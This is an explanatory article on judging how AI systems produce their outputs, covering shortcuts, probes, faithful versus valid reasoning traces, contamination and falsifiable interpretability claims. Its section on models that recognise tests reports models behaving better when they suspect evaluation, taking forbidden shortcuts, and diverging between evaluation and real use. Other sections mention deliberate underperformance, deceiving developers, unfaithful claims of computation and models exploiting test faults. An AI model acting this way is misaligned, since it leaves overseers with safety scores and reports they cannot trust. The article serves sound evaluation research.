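# Process-based evaluation of AI systems: judging how outputs are produced

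## What it means to evaluate how an AI system reaches its output

Process-based evaluation of an AI system scores how the system produced its output. An evaluator may check whether the written reasoning is sound, whether the system followed its rules while it worked, or which internal computation led to the answer. Most tests of AI use outcome-based evaluation, which is simpler. They compare the final answer with an answer key, or check that a task ended in the right state, and count the successes. The two methods can give different verdicts on the same system doing the same task.

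Suppose a mathematics exam asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and two students both answer 5,050. One paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, got fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplied. The other copied the answer from a neighbour. An examiner who marks only the final answer gives both full marks. Those marks are correct for the answer, but they are a poor guide to how each student will do on the next exam. If it asks for the sum up to 200, the first student can use the same method to get 20,100, while the second would have to copy again. An examiner who asks to see the working is already doing a crude form of process-based evaluation, since a determined copyist will copy the working too.

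Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two AI models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a developer who has only accuracy scores has very little to debug with.

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered questions by tapping a hoof and appeared to add, read and know the calendar. In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with number cards. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. With large blinders on, he got 2 of 35 answers right when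 he could not see the questioner, and 89% right when he could. The questioners were unknowingly leaning forward slightly after asking and jerking their heads up a little when the count reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

The horse had answered correctly and no one had committed fraud, but the correct answers did not show that it could do arithmetic. In AI testing, a cue that allows a system to answer correctly without the ability being tested is called a shortcut.

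### Where an evaluator can look

To see what an evaluator can inspect, suppose a manager asks an AI agent for last month's sales total. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a database or a browser, reads the result and chooses its next step. The agent correctly answers 4,200 units.

The easiest thing to inspect is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working toward its answer. Suppose the trace contains a plan to query the sales table and add up the rows. An evaluator can check the plan line by line and find nothing wrong with it, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model got its answer by carrying out the plan.

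The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final state. Here it shows that the agent, like the second student, didn't do the work itself. It never queried the table, but copied the total from a summary that the finance department had saved. Nwadike and colleagues note that an evaluator can replay such tool calls and compare them with what the model claimed to have done. A fixed rule can settle some of these checks, but others need judgement, and developers increasingly use a second model for those. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an *agent-as-a-judge* is a judging model that uses tools to inspect an agent's steps as well as its final answer.

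Trajectories can also leave the source of an answer unclear. If the agent had both queried the table and opened the summary, the record would contain both actions but not show which of the two numbers ended up in the answer. Finding out would require examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input. This takes white-box access, meaning permission to inspect and alter the model's weights and activations, which outside researchers do not have for many of the leading systems. Largely for this reason, Nwadike and colleagues prefer written traces and tool logs as the general basis for evaluation.

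### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A long answer takes thousands of these runs.

Within a run, everything is arithmetic. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the list for the word "it" can take something over from the noun that "it" stands for. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately, and often supplies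 stored facts. Neither part wipes out what was there before. Leaving aside some rescaling, the sum for each position is:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

This computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the lists themselves and the intermediate results, which the model computes again for each input.

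Nobody labels these numbers, so researchers search them for features, patterns that they take to stand for one concept. A feature is often a direction, which is a fixed combination of amounts across the whole list. The more of that combination a list contains, the more strongly the feature is active. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it both predicts the presence of the concept and influences the behaviour connected with it. They warn that many of the patterns researchers have extracted may not influence that behaviour. A mechanism is the larger set of internal parts and steps that together cause some behaviour.

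In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude, the company's model, for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, connected to a separate concept for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones during the computation, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

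That experiment is possible because the model is a program. The computer holds each layer's activations in memory, so a researcher can read them by copying them out, or overwrite some of them and let the remaining layers run on the altered numbers. Barez and colleagues contrast this with biological brains, whose states are far harder to access.

Even with full access to the numbers, researchers are still far from understanding them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, still list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a hard case.

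The layered design also explains why a model's written reasoning can be part of its computation. A single run passes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model therefore cannot extend a run when a problem needs more sequential steps, but it can write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next run. If a problem is hard enough, some of the work has to pass through the text, but the model may solve an easier problem without relying on what it writes.

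### Information that is present but not used

A car's fuel gauge shows how much fuel is in the tank, but the engine doesn't depend on the gauge to run. The engine stops if the tank is drained and keeps running if only the gauge is disconnected.

A language model's activations contain many kinds of information, which researchers often read with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to occur together with the property. Researchers can test for causation by changing the internal state and observing the output.

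Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, examined how models reach their outputs on a task where the right method is known in advance. They trained very small models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read from the activations how deeply nested each position was, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

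Nesting depth may still be useful to these models. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the same information helps to steer the attention step. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a model may hold a second copy of whatever the researcher removed. An erasure that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes it.

Two-layer models are also not much like commercial ones, but the gap does appear in larger models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) deals with grammar such as "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader must infer that Anna is the one leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe recovered this sort of relation with a score of 1.000, while the model's own behaviour scored 0.792. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe only to trials that the model had got wrong. In one test condition, the probe still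 recovered the right answer from inside the model 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

Investigators who look where information is easiest to read can end up studying the wrong part of the network. Attention consists of many units working in parallel, called heads. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) finds little overlap between the heads that best encode how far into the future a text refers and the heads that causally use this information.

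### Valid traces and faithful traces

Evaluators of AI need to distinguish whether a model's reasoning trace is correct from whether it shows how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call these qualities validity and faithfulness. A trace is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. For example, a student who copies correct working along with the answer hands in a derivation that is valid but not faithful, because the student didn't use it to get the answer.

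Anthropic found a clear case of an explanation that was valid but not faithful in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it is not what the researchers saw inside the model. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it.

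Traces written on the way to an answer can be wrong in the same way as that after-the-fact explanation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step in its trace, the square root of 64. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of it. The cosine result is less certain because the method captures little of the computation and could have missed the calculation.

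In the opposite case, a trace is faithful but invalid. Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64, writes that it strikes out the two sixes, and answers 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid. If the model really works this way, its trace is faithful, and for 12/24 it will strike out the twos and answer 1/4 again, when the right answer is 1/2. An evaluator who read the first trace could predict this error, while one who checked only the result would score the first answer as a success.

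Nwadike and colleagues hold that validity most directly supports a claim about reasoning ability. This seems right for a mathematics test. But someone who reads traces to catch an agent planning a forbidden action depends much more on faithfulness, because a flawless account of something the agent did not do would mislead them.

### Measuring a process and training on it

Developers can also use judgements about steps to train a model. In this approach, called process supervision, they reward good steps as well as, or instead of, good final answers. The same data can be used for evaluation and training. Nwadike and colleagues note that PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, is used both to measure the validity of steps and to optimise it.

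Scoring a model's reasoning traces leaves the model unchanged, but training on those scores pushes it towards whatever raises them. That may be better reasoning, or it may be text that the scorer rates highly for other reasons, and the same scores cannot be used to distinguish the two. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* makes this point about reward models, which score outputs without written criteria. Once their scores have been used to train a model or select a version of it, the change needs an independent test. The effect of selection is easy to overlook because it involves no training on the scores. If a developer builds ten versions and keeps the one with the best step scores, that version came first partly because of luck and the scorer's biases. Measuring how much they contributed requires new problems and a different scorer.

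## Why correct outputs can be too little evidence, and when they are enough

As with the two students, a good test score predicts how well an AI system will answer new questions only if the process that produced its right answers on the test also works on those questions.

A program that doubles its input and a program that squares it both return 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, so a test made of those two items gives both full marks. Given a 3, the first returns 6 and the second returns 9. Even on a much larger test, two mechanisms can agree on every item, and so get the same score, but differ on other inputs. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation and so does not show which one is true.

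Correct outputs on a test can be too little evidence when training could easily have produced a specific rival mechanism that would also pass the test but fail on other inputs people care about. The mere possibility of such a mechanism is not enough reason to discount the test. For any finite test, someone could write a program that gets every item right and goes wrong everywhere else, so by that standard no test could support a claim about anything beyond its own items. Most of these programs are no cause for worry, because training is very unlikely to produce them.

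A rival explanation for correct outputs usually comes from a cue in the test items. In an invented example, a test has 100 yes-or-no questions about short passages. In 90 of them, the right answer happens to be "no" if the passage contains the word "not" and "yes" if it doesn't. One model checks only for that word and scores 90%. Another works out what each passage means and also scores 90%, with the same accuracy whether or not the cue gives the right answer. On a new test where the cue gives the right answer only half the time, the first model scores 50% and the second still scores 90%.

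| | Cue right on 90% of items | Cue right on 50% of items | Only items where the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only the cue | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Model that reasons | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows that the original test already contained some evidence about the mechanism. On the test's ten misleading items, the cue-only model gets none right and the reasoning model gets about nine. This difference isn't visible in the total score, but an evaluator who suspected the cue could have found it by scoring those ten items separately.

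Real models may mix the two methods. If a model uses the cue on a share p of the items and reasons on the rest, it scores 90% on the original test whatever p is. On the new test its expected score is:

0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p

A score of 70% could then mean either that the model uses the cue half the time or that it never uses the cue and finds the new passages harder. Scoring the items where the cue helps separately from those where it misleads distinguishes these explanations. A model that uses the cue half the time should get 95% right where the cue helps and 45% where it misleads, while a model that only finds the passages harder should get about 70% of both.

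All of this takes nothing more than answers and an answer key. It does require someone to suspect the word "not".

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

Language researchers encountered this problem with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is playing the violin on a stage" implies "A woman is making music" and contradicts "Nobody is on the stage".

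In 2018 two research groups, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak, tested models that saw only one sentence of each pair. Lee and colleagues recount that such models could classify pairs in popular datasets correctly, even though the task is defined by the relation between the two sentences. People had written many of the second sentences on request, and their habits left cues. For instance, they often used words like "nobody" when asked to write a contradiction.

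Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen examined a different shortcut in 2019 that uses both sentences. A model using this shortcut labels the second sentence as following from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This gives the right answer for "The nurse and the driver laughed" and "The driver laughed", but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The nurse beside the driver laughed". McCoy and colleagues built a test with many pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer, and models that had done well on the standard test did badly on it.

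The 2018 results showed that these datasets permit a shortcut based on cues in one sentence, but they didn't show that a given model trained on both sentences takes it instead of comparing them. A model that sees only one sentence has to rely on the cues in it, while a model that sees both could use either those cues or the relation between the sentences. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger tested this in 2022 by editing the first sentence of a pair and leaving the second, with its cues, unchanged. They found that models trained in the usual way on both sentences do not necessarily rely on the one-sentence shortcut.

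Lee and colleagues conclude that evaluation alone often cannot determine what a model understands, and that researchers should examine the mechanism. The episode only partly supports this, because Srikanth and Rudinger made progress by choosing better inputs, without examining the model's internals. It more strongly supports another complaint by Lee and colleagues, that researchers found these flaws by chance or intuition and had to build a new set of examples by hand to expose each one.

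### Answers from memory

A model can also score well because it has seen the test before. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where test questions circulate, often with their answers. Evaluators call this contamination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to 50 of the 100 questions on a test. It will get those 50 right and about 30 of the others, for a score of about 80%. On a new test of the same difficulty, it will score about 60%.

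In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of answering from memory. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written an enormous but finite list of every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. Whatever a person typed, the machine would look up the conversation so far and return the next line. It could pass for a human being for the whole hour, yet Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the list. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

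No one could build Block's machine, because the list of conversations it would need to store is far too long. This doesn't damage the argument, which is about what "intelligent" means, but it limits what an evaluator can take from it. Any real system that relied on stored conversations would soon run out of them, and new questions would expose it. An evaluator who only wants to predict performance can therefore treat memorisation as a practical problem and test for it with new questions, without having to define intelligence.

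*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes a smaller case in which the two concerns diverge. One system predicts how far an object falls in a given number of seconds by looking it up in a table of past observations. Another computes the distance from the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so it can be less accurate than the table for times in the table. In the example, the table gets 83% of the test right and the formula gets 76%.

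The table is the better choice for someone who needs predictions only for the times it lists. The formula is better for someone who might need a prediction for 2.5 seconds, when the table lists only whole seconds. It gives about 31 metres. Chen and colleagues think that which system understands falling objects better depends on one's account of understanding. If understanding is what a system can do, the score may be part of understanding itself. If it depends on what the system has inside, the score is only indirect evidence, and here it is misleading. They do not choose between the accounts, but they advise saying which one a claim relies on, because otherwise people who agree on every score can still disagree about what the scores show.

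### Models that recognise the test

Fresh questions and better-chosen inputs help only if a model treats the test like any other work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, has become common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the weakening of several properties that let people oversee AI agents. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

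A model that always follows its rules and a model that follows them only when the situation looks like a test will both follow them on every item that looks like a test. Adding more such items therefore can't distinguish the two models.

The 96% figure, though, covers only recognising a test, not behaving differently because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) looked for a change in behaviour by giving models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. It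 covers one environment and one added line, which peralice picked because it had been the most telling in earlier experiments.

Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this in all six models they studied at OpenAI. They compared safety evaluations with similar situations from real use, all long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

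When an evaluator finds signs of evaluation awareness, the safety score may be too high or too low, so the evaluator cannot simply lower it. The size of the error may depend on what the model inferred the test was about.

Internal evidence might help here, since it could link the recognition to a particular decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to find such links. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's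 behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, cites evaluation awareness as a challenge in its discussion of the Code.

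### What looking inside could add

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that behavioural tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a poor way to find out whether it is deceiving its developers. To check for a capability, developers can train the model directly on the task, and a model that was holding back would have to resist that training. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already behaves as they want, so further training on good behaviour gives it no reason to change. A test for deception would have to work on a capable model that is trying to avoid detection.

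Hubinger therefore proposed evaluating developers as well as testing their models' behaviour. Developers would have to show that they understood what sort of model they had trained and why they had got it, and more capable models would require greater understanding.

As Hubinger acknowledged, the proposal left it very unclear how anyone could demonstrate that they understood a model. One candidate was causal scrubbing, a method that replaces the parts of the computation that are irrelevant to some behaviour under a given explanation, and checks that the behaviour survives. But an explanation under which every part of the model was relevant would leave nothing to replace, so it would pass without explaining anything. The proposal would also still require someone to examine the model, since a developer's confidence is worth little without evidence.

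Lee and colleagues specify three possible uses for such evidence, the simplest of which is repairing a known fault. Some image models first predict concepts chosen by experts, then base their answer on those concepts. In one study of knee X-rays, performance improved significantly when experts edited the predicted concepts. The outcome revealed the error, but the intermediate step showed where to fix it. This depends on experts having supplied the right concepts, which often do not carry over to another task.

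Examining the process can also reveal a faulty mechanism behind a good output. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. The model writes "El doctor", which is a valid translation. It may have used the masculine as a default, as Spanish often does, or it may have inferred from the profession that the person was a man. If the law forbids using a protected characteristic, a bank or an employer could face the same question about a model whose individual decisions all look defensible.

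Looking inside the network does not always settle the matter. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a unit in the network that is active for all of them and causes the masculine form. They could describe it as a detector of doctors, which would suggest bias, or as a detector of men, which would not. Both descriptions fit that data equally well, so the internal evidence is underdetermined too. As before, the remedy is to try inputs on which the descriptions differ, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

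The most ambitious use is predicting failures no one has seen. If researchers found that a model's internal representations of profession and gender were entangled, they could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone complained about a translation. That would answer the objection that someone has to suspect a shortcut before testing for it. This use is still mostly an aspiration. Lee and colleagues judge that none of the four families of methods they assess yet meets all their scientific standards, and they report that current tools have trouble detecting misleading correlations, particularly on data unlike the data they were built on.

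### The case for behavioural tests

Pfungst used behavioural tests to explain Clever Hans's answers, without examining the horse's brain. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to study AI agents in much the same way, by observing, disturbing and interpreting their behaviour.

Like Lee and colleagues, they put little faith in a success rate alone. In their opening example, two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. Anyone who watched the meetings would know the difference. Evaluators can learn much of what they want to know about a process by watching it in this way, without access to weights or activations.

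Advocates of process-based evaluation draw their best evidence from robotics. In a 2021 study using simulated machines, researchers restricted a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off. It matched conventional controllers on the standard score, but such violent switching can damage the hardware of a physical robot. Inspecting the controller's actions would have revealed this problem, which the score did not reflect.

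Another study, from 2023, compared learned walking programs with a simple oscillator that repeats a rhythm and ignores the sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned programs got much worse, while the oscillator kept working. The actions alone might not have shown which controller depended on its sensors, but adding noise did. The result also went against the natural assumption that the more sophisticated method would be more robust.

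Behavioural tests like these have the advantage of measuring what people are worried about. If noise makes a robot fall over, the finding is already about the robot's safety. A finding about an internal feature needs a further argument to connect it to safety, and that argument is often missing. Barez and colleagues organise their survey of methods for looking inside models around the question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The risks they discuss include false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding, and diverting effort from other safety work.

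Behavioural tests are weakest where the evaluator cannot create the relevant conditions. Evaluators cannot introduce a disturbance they have not thought of, and a model that recognises a disturbance as part of a test may respond to being tested instead. Barez and colleagues, despite their doubts about the alternative, hold that standard behavioural safety methods are not robust to a model that deceives its developers. Cherep and colleagues describe their programme as complementary to work on internal mechanisms. Internal evidence can suggest which cue to vary, and a behavioural test can then show whether varying it changes the system's behaviour.

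This suggests that an evaluator with limited time should start with behaviour. If a different mechanism could plausibly explain the correct outputs, and would give different answers on inputs that are easy to test, trying those inputs will usually reveal more about how the model works than a long study of its activations. Studying the activations becomes more worthwhile as such inputs become harder to find, or as the model gets better at recognising them.

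### When the outcome is enough

The underdetermination argument relies on inputs that the test left out, and sometimes there are none. A program that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs, and an evaluator can test them all. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, and all the answers are right, it makes no difference whether it adds the numbers or looks up the sums.

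Hardly any interesting system is that small, but correct outputs are also enough when people can check every one before they rely on it. If a model reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, and the answer is no less correct if the model guessed it. Similarly, a computer can check that each step of a mathematical proof in a formal language follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, the theorem is proved whether the model understood it, recalled the proof from its training data or found it by chance after thousands of failed attempts. Nobody needs to predict whether the model's next proof will be right, because the computer will check that one too.

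Checking an output is enough only for what the check covers. A computer can verify a proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Most software tests don't prove that a program is correct, because they try it on a limited number of inputs, so the underdetermination argument applies to the program. A correct proof also doesn't show what else an agent did while producing it, such as whether it copied files it had no permission to open.

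Outputs can also be enough evidence when nobody checks each one, if the claim is about average accuracy and the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose an archive has 200,000 old forms to sort. An evaluator picks 1,000 at random, and the model sorts 900 of them correctly. Its accuracy on the whole archive is then roughly 88% to 92%, with 95% confidence. This estimate holds even if the model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works about as often in the archive as in the sample. It no longer holds if the archive starts to take in forms of a new design. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If the model relies on a cue that misleads it mostly on forms from one group of people, that group bears most of the errors.

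A single success can be enough to show that a system is able to do something. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without outside help, the people responsible for real networks have reason to act, whatever went on inside the model. But the evaluator has to rule out that the model had seen the solution or exploited a fault in the test, as AISI has caught models trying to do. Failure is much weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability. Cherep and colleagues cite a warning from animal research, where scientists have repeatedly concluded that animals lacked an ability when the test was badly designed. A model may also have failed on purpose.

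Claims that a system will never do a certain thing are the hardest to support from outcomes. Suppose a company wants to give an agent access to its payment system because the agent made no unauthorised transfers in 1,000 test runs. If the runs were a fair sample of real use, they would suggest a rate below about 3 in 1,000, which is not very reassuring for an agent that will handle 10,000 payments a week. The company could run more tests, or require a person to approve each transfer, which would bring back the check on every output. If it does neither, it needs some reason to think that whatever prevented unauthorised transfers in the tests will also prevent them in real use.

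## Stating a testable claim about the process and getting the access to test it

An evaluator has to turn a worry about a model into a claim that a test could refute. "The model may be biased" is a reasonable worry, but no experiment could contradict it, because if one test finds nothing, the bias may be somewhere else. To make the worry testable, the evaluator has to name the suspected mechanism and the most plausible rival explanation, find inputs for which the two predict different results, and say beforehand which result would refute the claim.

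The payment agent made no unauthorised transfers in 1,000 test runs. The company might claim that the agent refuses forbidden transfers because it looks up whether the person asking has permission. Alternatively, the forbidden requests in the tests might all have used odd wording, and the agent might be reacting to that. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a forbidden request in ordinary language. If the agent makes the transfer, the company's claim is wrong, however many oddly worded requests the agent has refused.

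Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, revise a claim in steps until it can be proved false. The claim is about selective neurons, which are single units of a network that respond mainly to one thing, such as curves. The first version is that selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because it is unclear what it would mean for it to be false. The second version is that if selectivity matters, researchers will find selective neurons. That prediction could fail, but finding such neurons would show little, since a network can contain them without needing them. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a text model, but others later reported that removing it had minimal effect on the model's ability to label sentiment.

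The third version adds an experiment. If the network needs selective neurons to reach its best accuracy, switching them off should lower that accuracy. The final version adds that switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, with larger drops for neurons that are more selective. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons. In that case, removing the spread-out pattern for curves should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

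### A unit for doctors or a unit for men

The translation example from Lee and colleagues needs the same treatment. The unit that causes the masculine "El doctor" could be detecting doctors or men, because the two always appear together in the imagined training data. (Lee and colleagues say the model translates from Spanish to English, but their example goes from English to Spanish.)

Lee and colleagues hold that a unit for men would not imply bias, because it would only be expressing the person's gender. That doesn't seem to follow, since a sentence like "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give a gender. If a unit for men is active on that sentence, an earlier part of the model may have classified the doctor as a man based on the profession, which is the bias people were worried about. Or the unit may stand for the masculine form, which the model uses by default unless the text points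 to a woman. That makes four readings of the unit, and a few invented sentences are enough to tell them apart.

| Sentence | Detects doctors | Detects men, only if the text says so | Detects men, stated or guessed from the job | Masculine unless the text points to a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope | active | active | active | active |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | active | silent | silent | silent |
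| The nurse lost his stethoscope | silent | active | active | active |
| The doctor lost a stethoscope | active | silent | active | active |
| The nurse lost a stethoscope | silent | silent | silent | active |

All four readings predict the same result for the first sentence, so testing more sentences like it would not help to choose between them. If the unit is inactive on the second sentence, the claim that it detects doctors is false. The fourth sentence is the one that raised the question, and the unit's activity there already rules out the reading that it responds only to men the text identifies. The last sentence, about a nurse of unstated gender, is needed to distinguish a guess based on the job from a grammatical default.

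A real test would need many professions, because the model might treat the word "nurse" unusually. It would also need a cut-off for counting a unit as active, since units in a real network are active to varying degrees.

If one reading of the unit proves reliable, it would reveal bias in a single translation, as Lee and colleagues point out. From outputs alone, bias is hard to see except as a pattern across many translations.

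### Three standards for claims about mechanisms

Lee and colleagues want claims about the process to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeating the analysis, including on somewhat different inputs, turns up the same mechanism. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

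In the translation example, reproducing the result on more ordinary sentences can't distinguish "detects doctors" from "detects men", because both would pass every time. Lee and colleagues therefore rely on prediction to choose between the two readings, which imply different results on unfamiliar sentences.

They also rate four common families of methods against these standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
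|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four methods gets a yes on all three questions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Concept bottleneck models are the type of concept-predicting model used on the knee X-rays. "Attention" here means explaining an output by the parts of the text the model attended to.

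Evidence supports the low mark for sparse autoencoders. In 2024, researchers used text in chat format to find a feature linked to a model's refusals, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Deliberately changing a feature can also work on one input and fail on a similar one, or alter behaviour it was meant to leave alone. Lee and colleagues give much less support for their ratings of probing.

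The table is best read as a description of how people usually use these methods, since testability depends on the individual claim. A picture of which words a model attended to is consistent with almost any account of its reasoning. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention links between brackets, the result could easily have contradicted their claim.

### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

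Even a good test makes mistakes, so an evaluator needs to know how far a result should change anyone's mind. Here is an invented case. Of all models of a certain type, 20% use a shortcut. A test flags 80% of the models that use it and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 use the shortcut and the test flags 160 of them. The other 800 are sound and the test flags 80 of those. That makes 240 flags, of which 160 are right:

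probability of a shortcut, given a flag = 160 / (160 + 80) ≈ 67%

A flag raises the probability that a model uses the shortcut from 20% to about 67%, which is enough to justify investigating but not to announce that the model cheats. Of the 760 models without a flag, 40 use the shortcut, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability to about 5%.

These figures depend heavily on how common the shortcut is. If only 2% of models use it, the same test gives 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so a flagged model has a 14% probability of using the shortcut. An evaluator can estimate the test's error rates by training some models with the shortcut and some without it, then running the test on both. The share of models that use the shortcut is harder to estimate and is often little more than a guess, so it makes sense to calculate the probability for several values.

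An evaluator can also weaken the evidence by trying three versions of the test and reporting a shortcut if any one of them raises a flag. If the versions make their errors independently, the three together will flag 99% of the models with the shortcut, but also 27% of the sound ones. The probability that a flagged model has the shortcut then falls from 67% to 48%. A reader who hears only about the version that raised the flag will still think it is 67%.

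The evaluator should write down the cut-off, the number of versions and the meaning of each possible result before running the test. It also helps to ask the company what it will do after each result. If it plans to release the model whatever the result, the test will not affect that decision.

### What each kind of access allows

The claim also determines how much access the evaluator needs. For the translation model, outputs alone can provide much of the evidence. An evaluator could submit sentences about 200 professions without mentioning gender and count the masculine translations. If nearly all are masculine, the model is probably using a default. If doctors come out masculine and nurses feminine, the profession is influencing the choice. But the outputs won't show whether the default or the profession produced one particular "El doctor".

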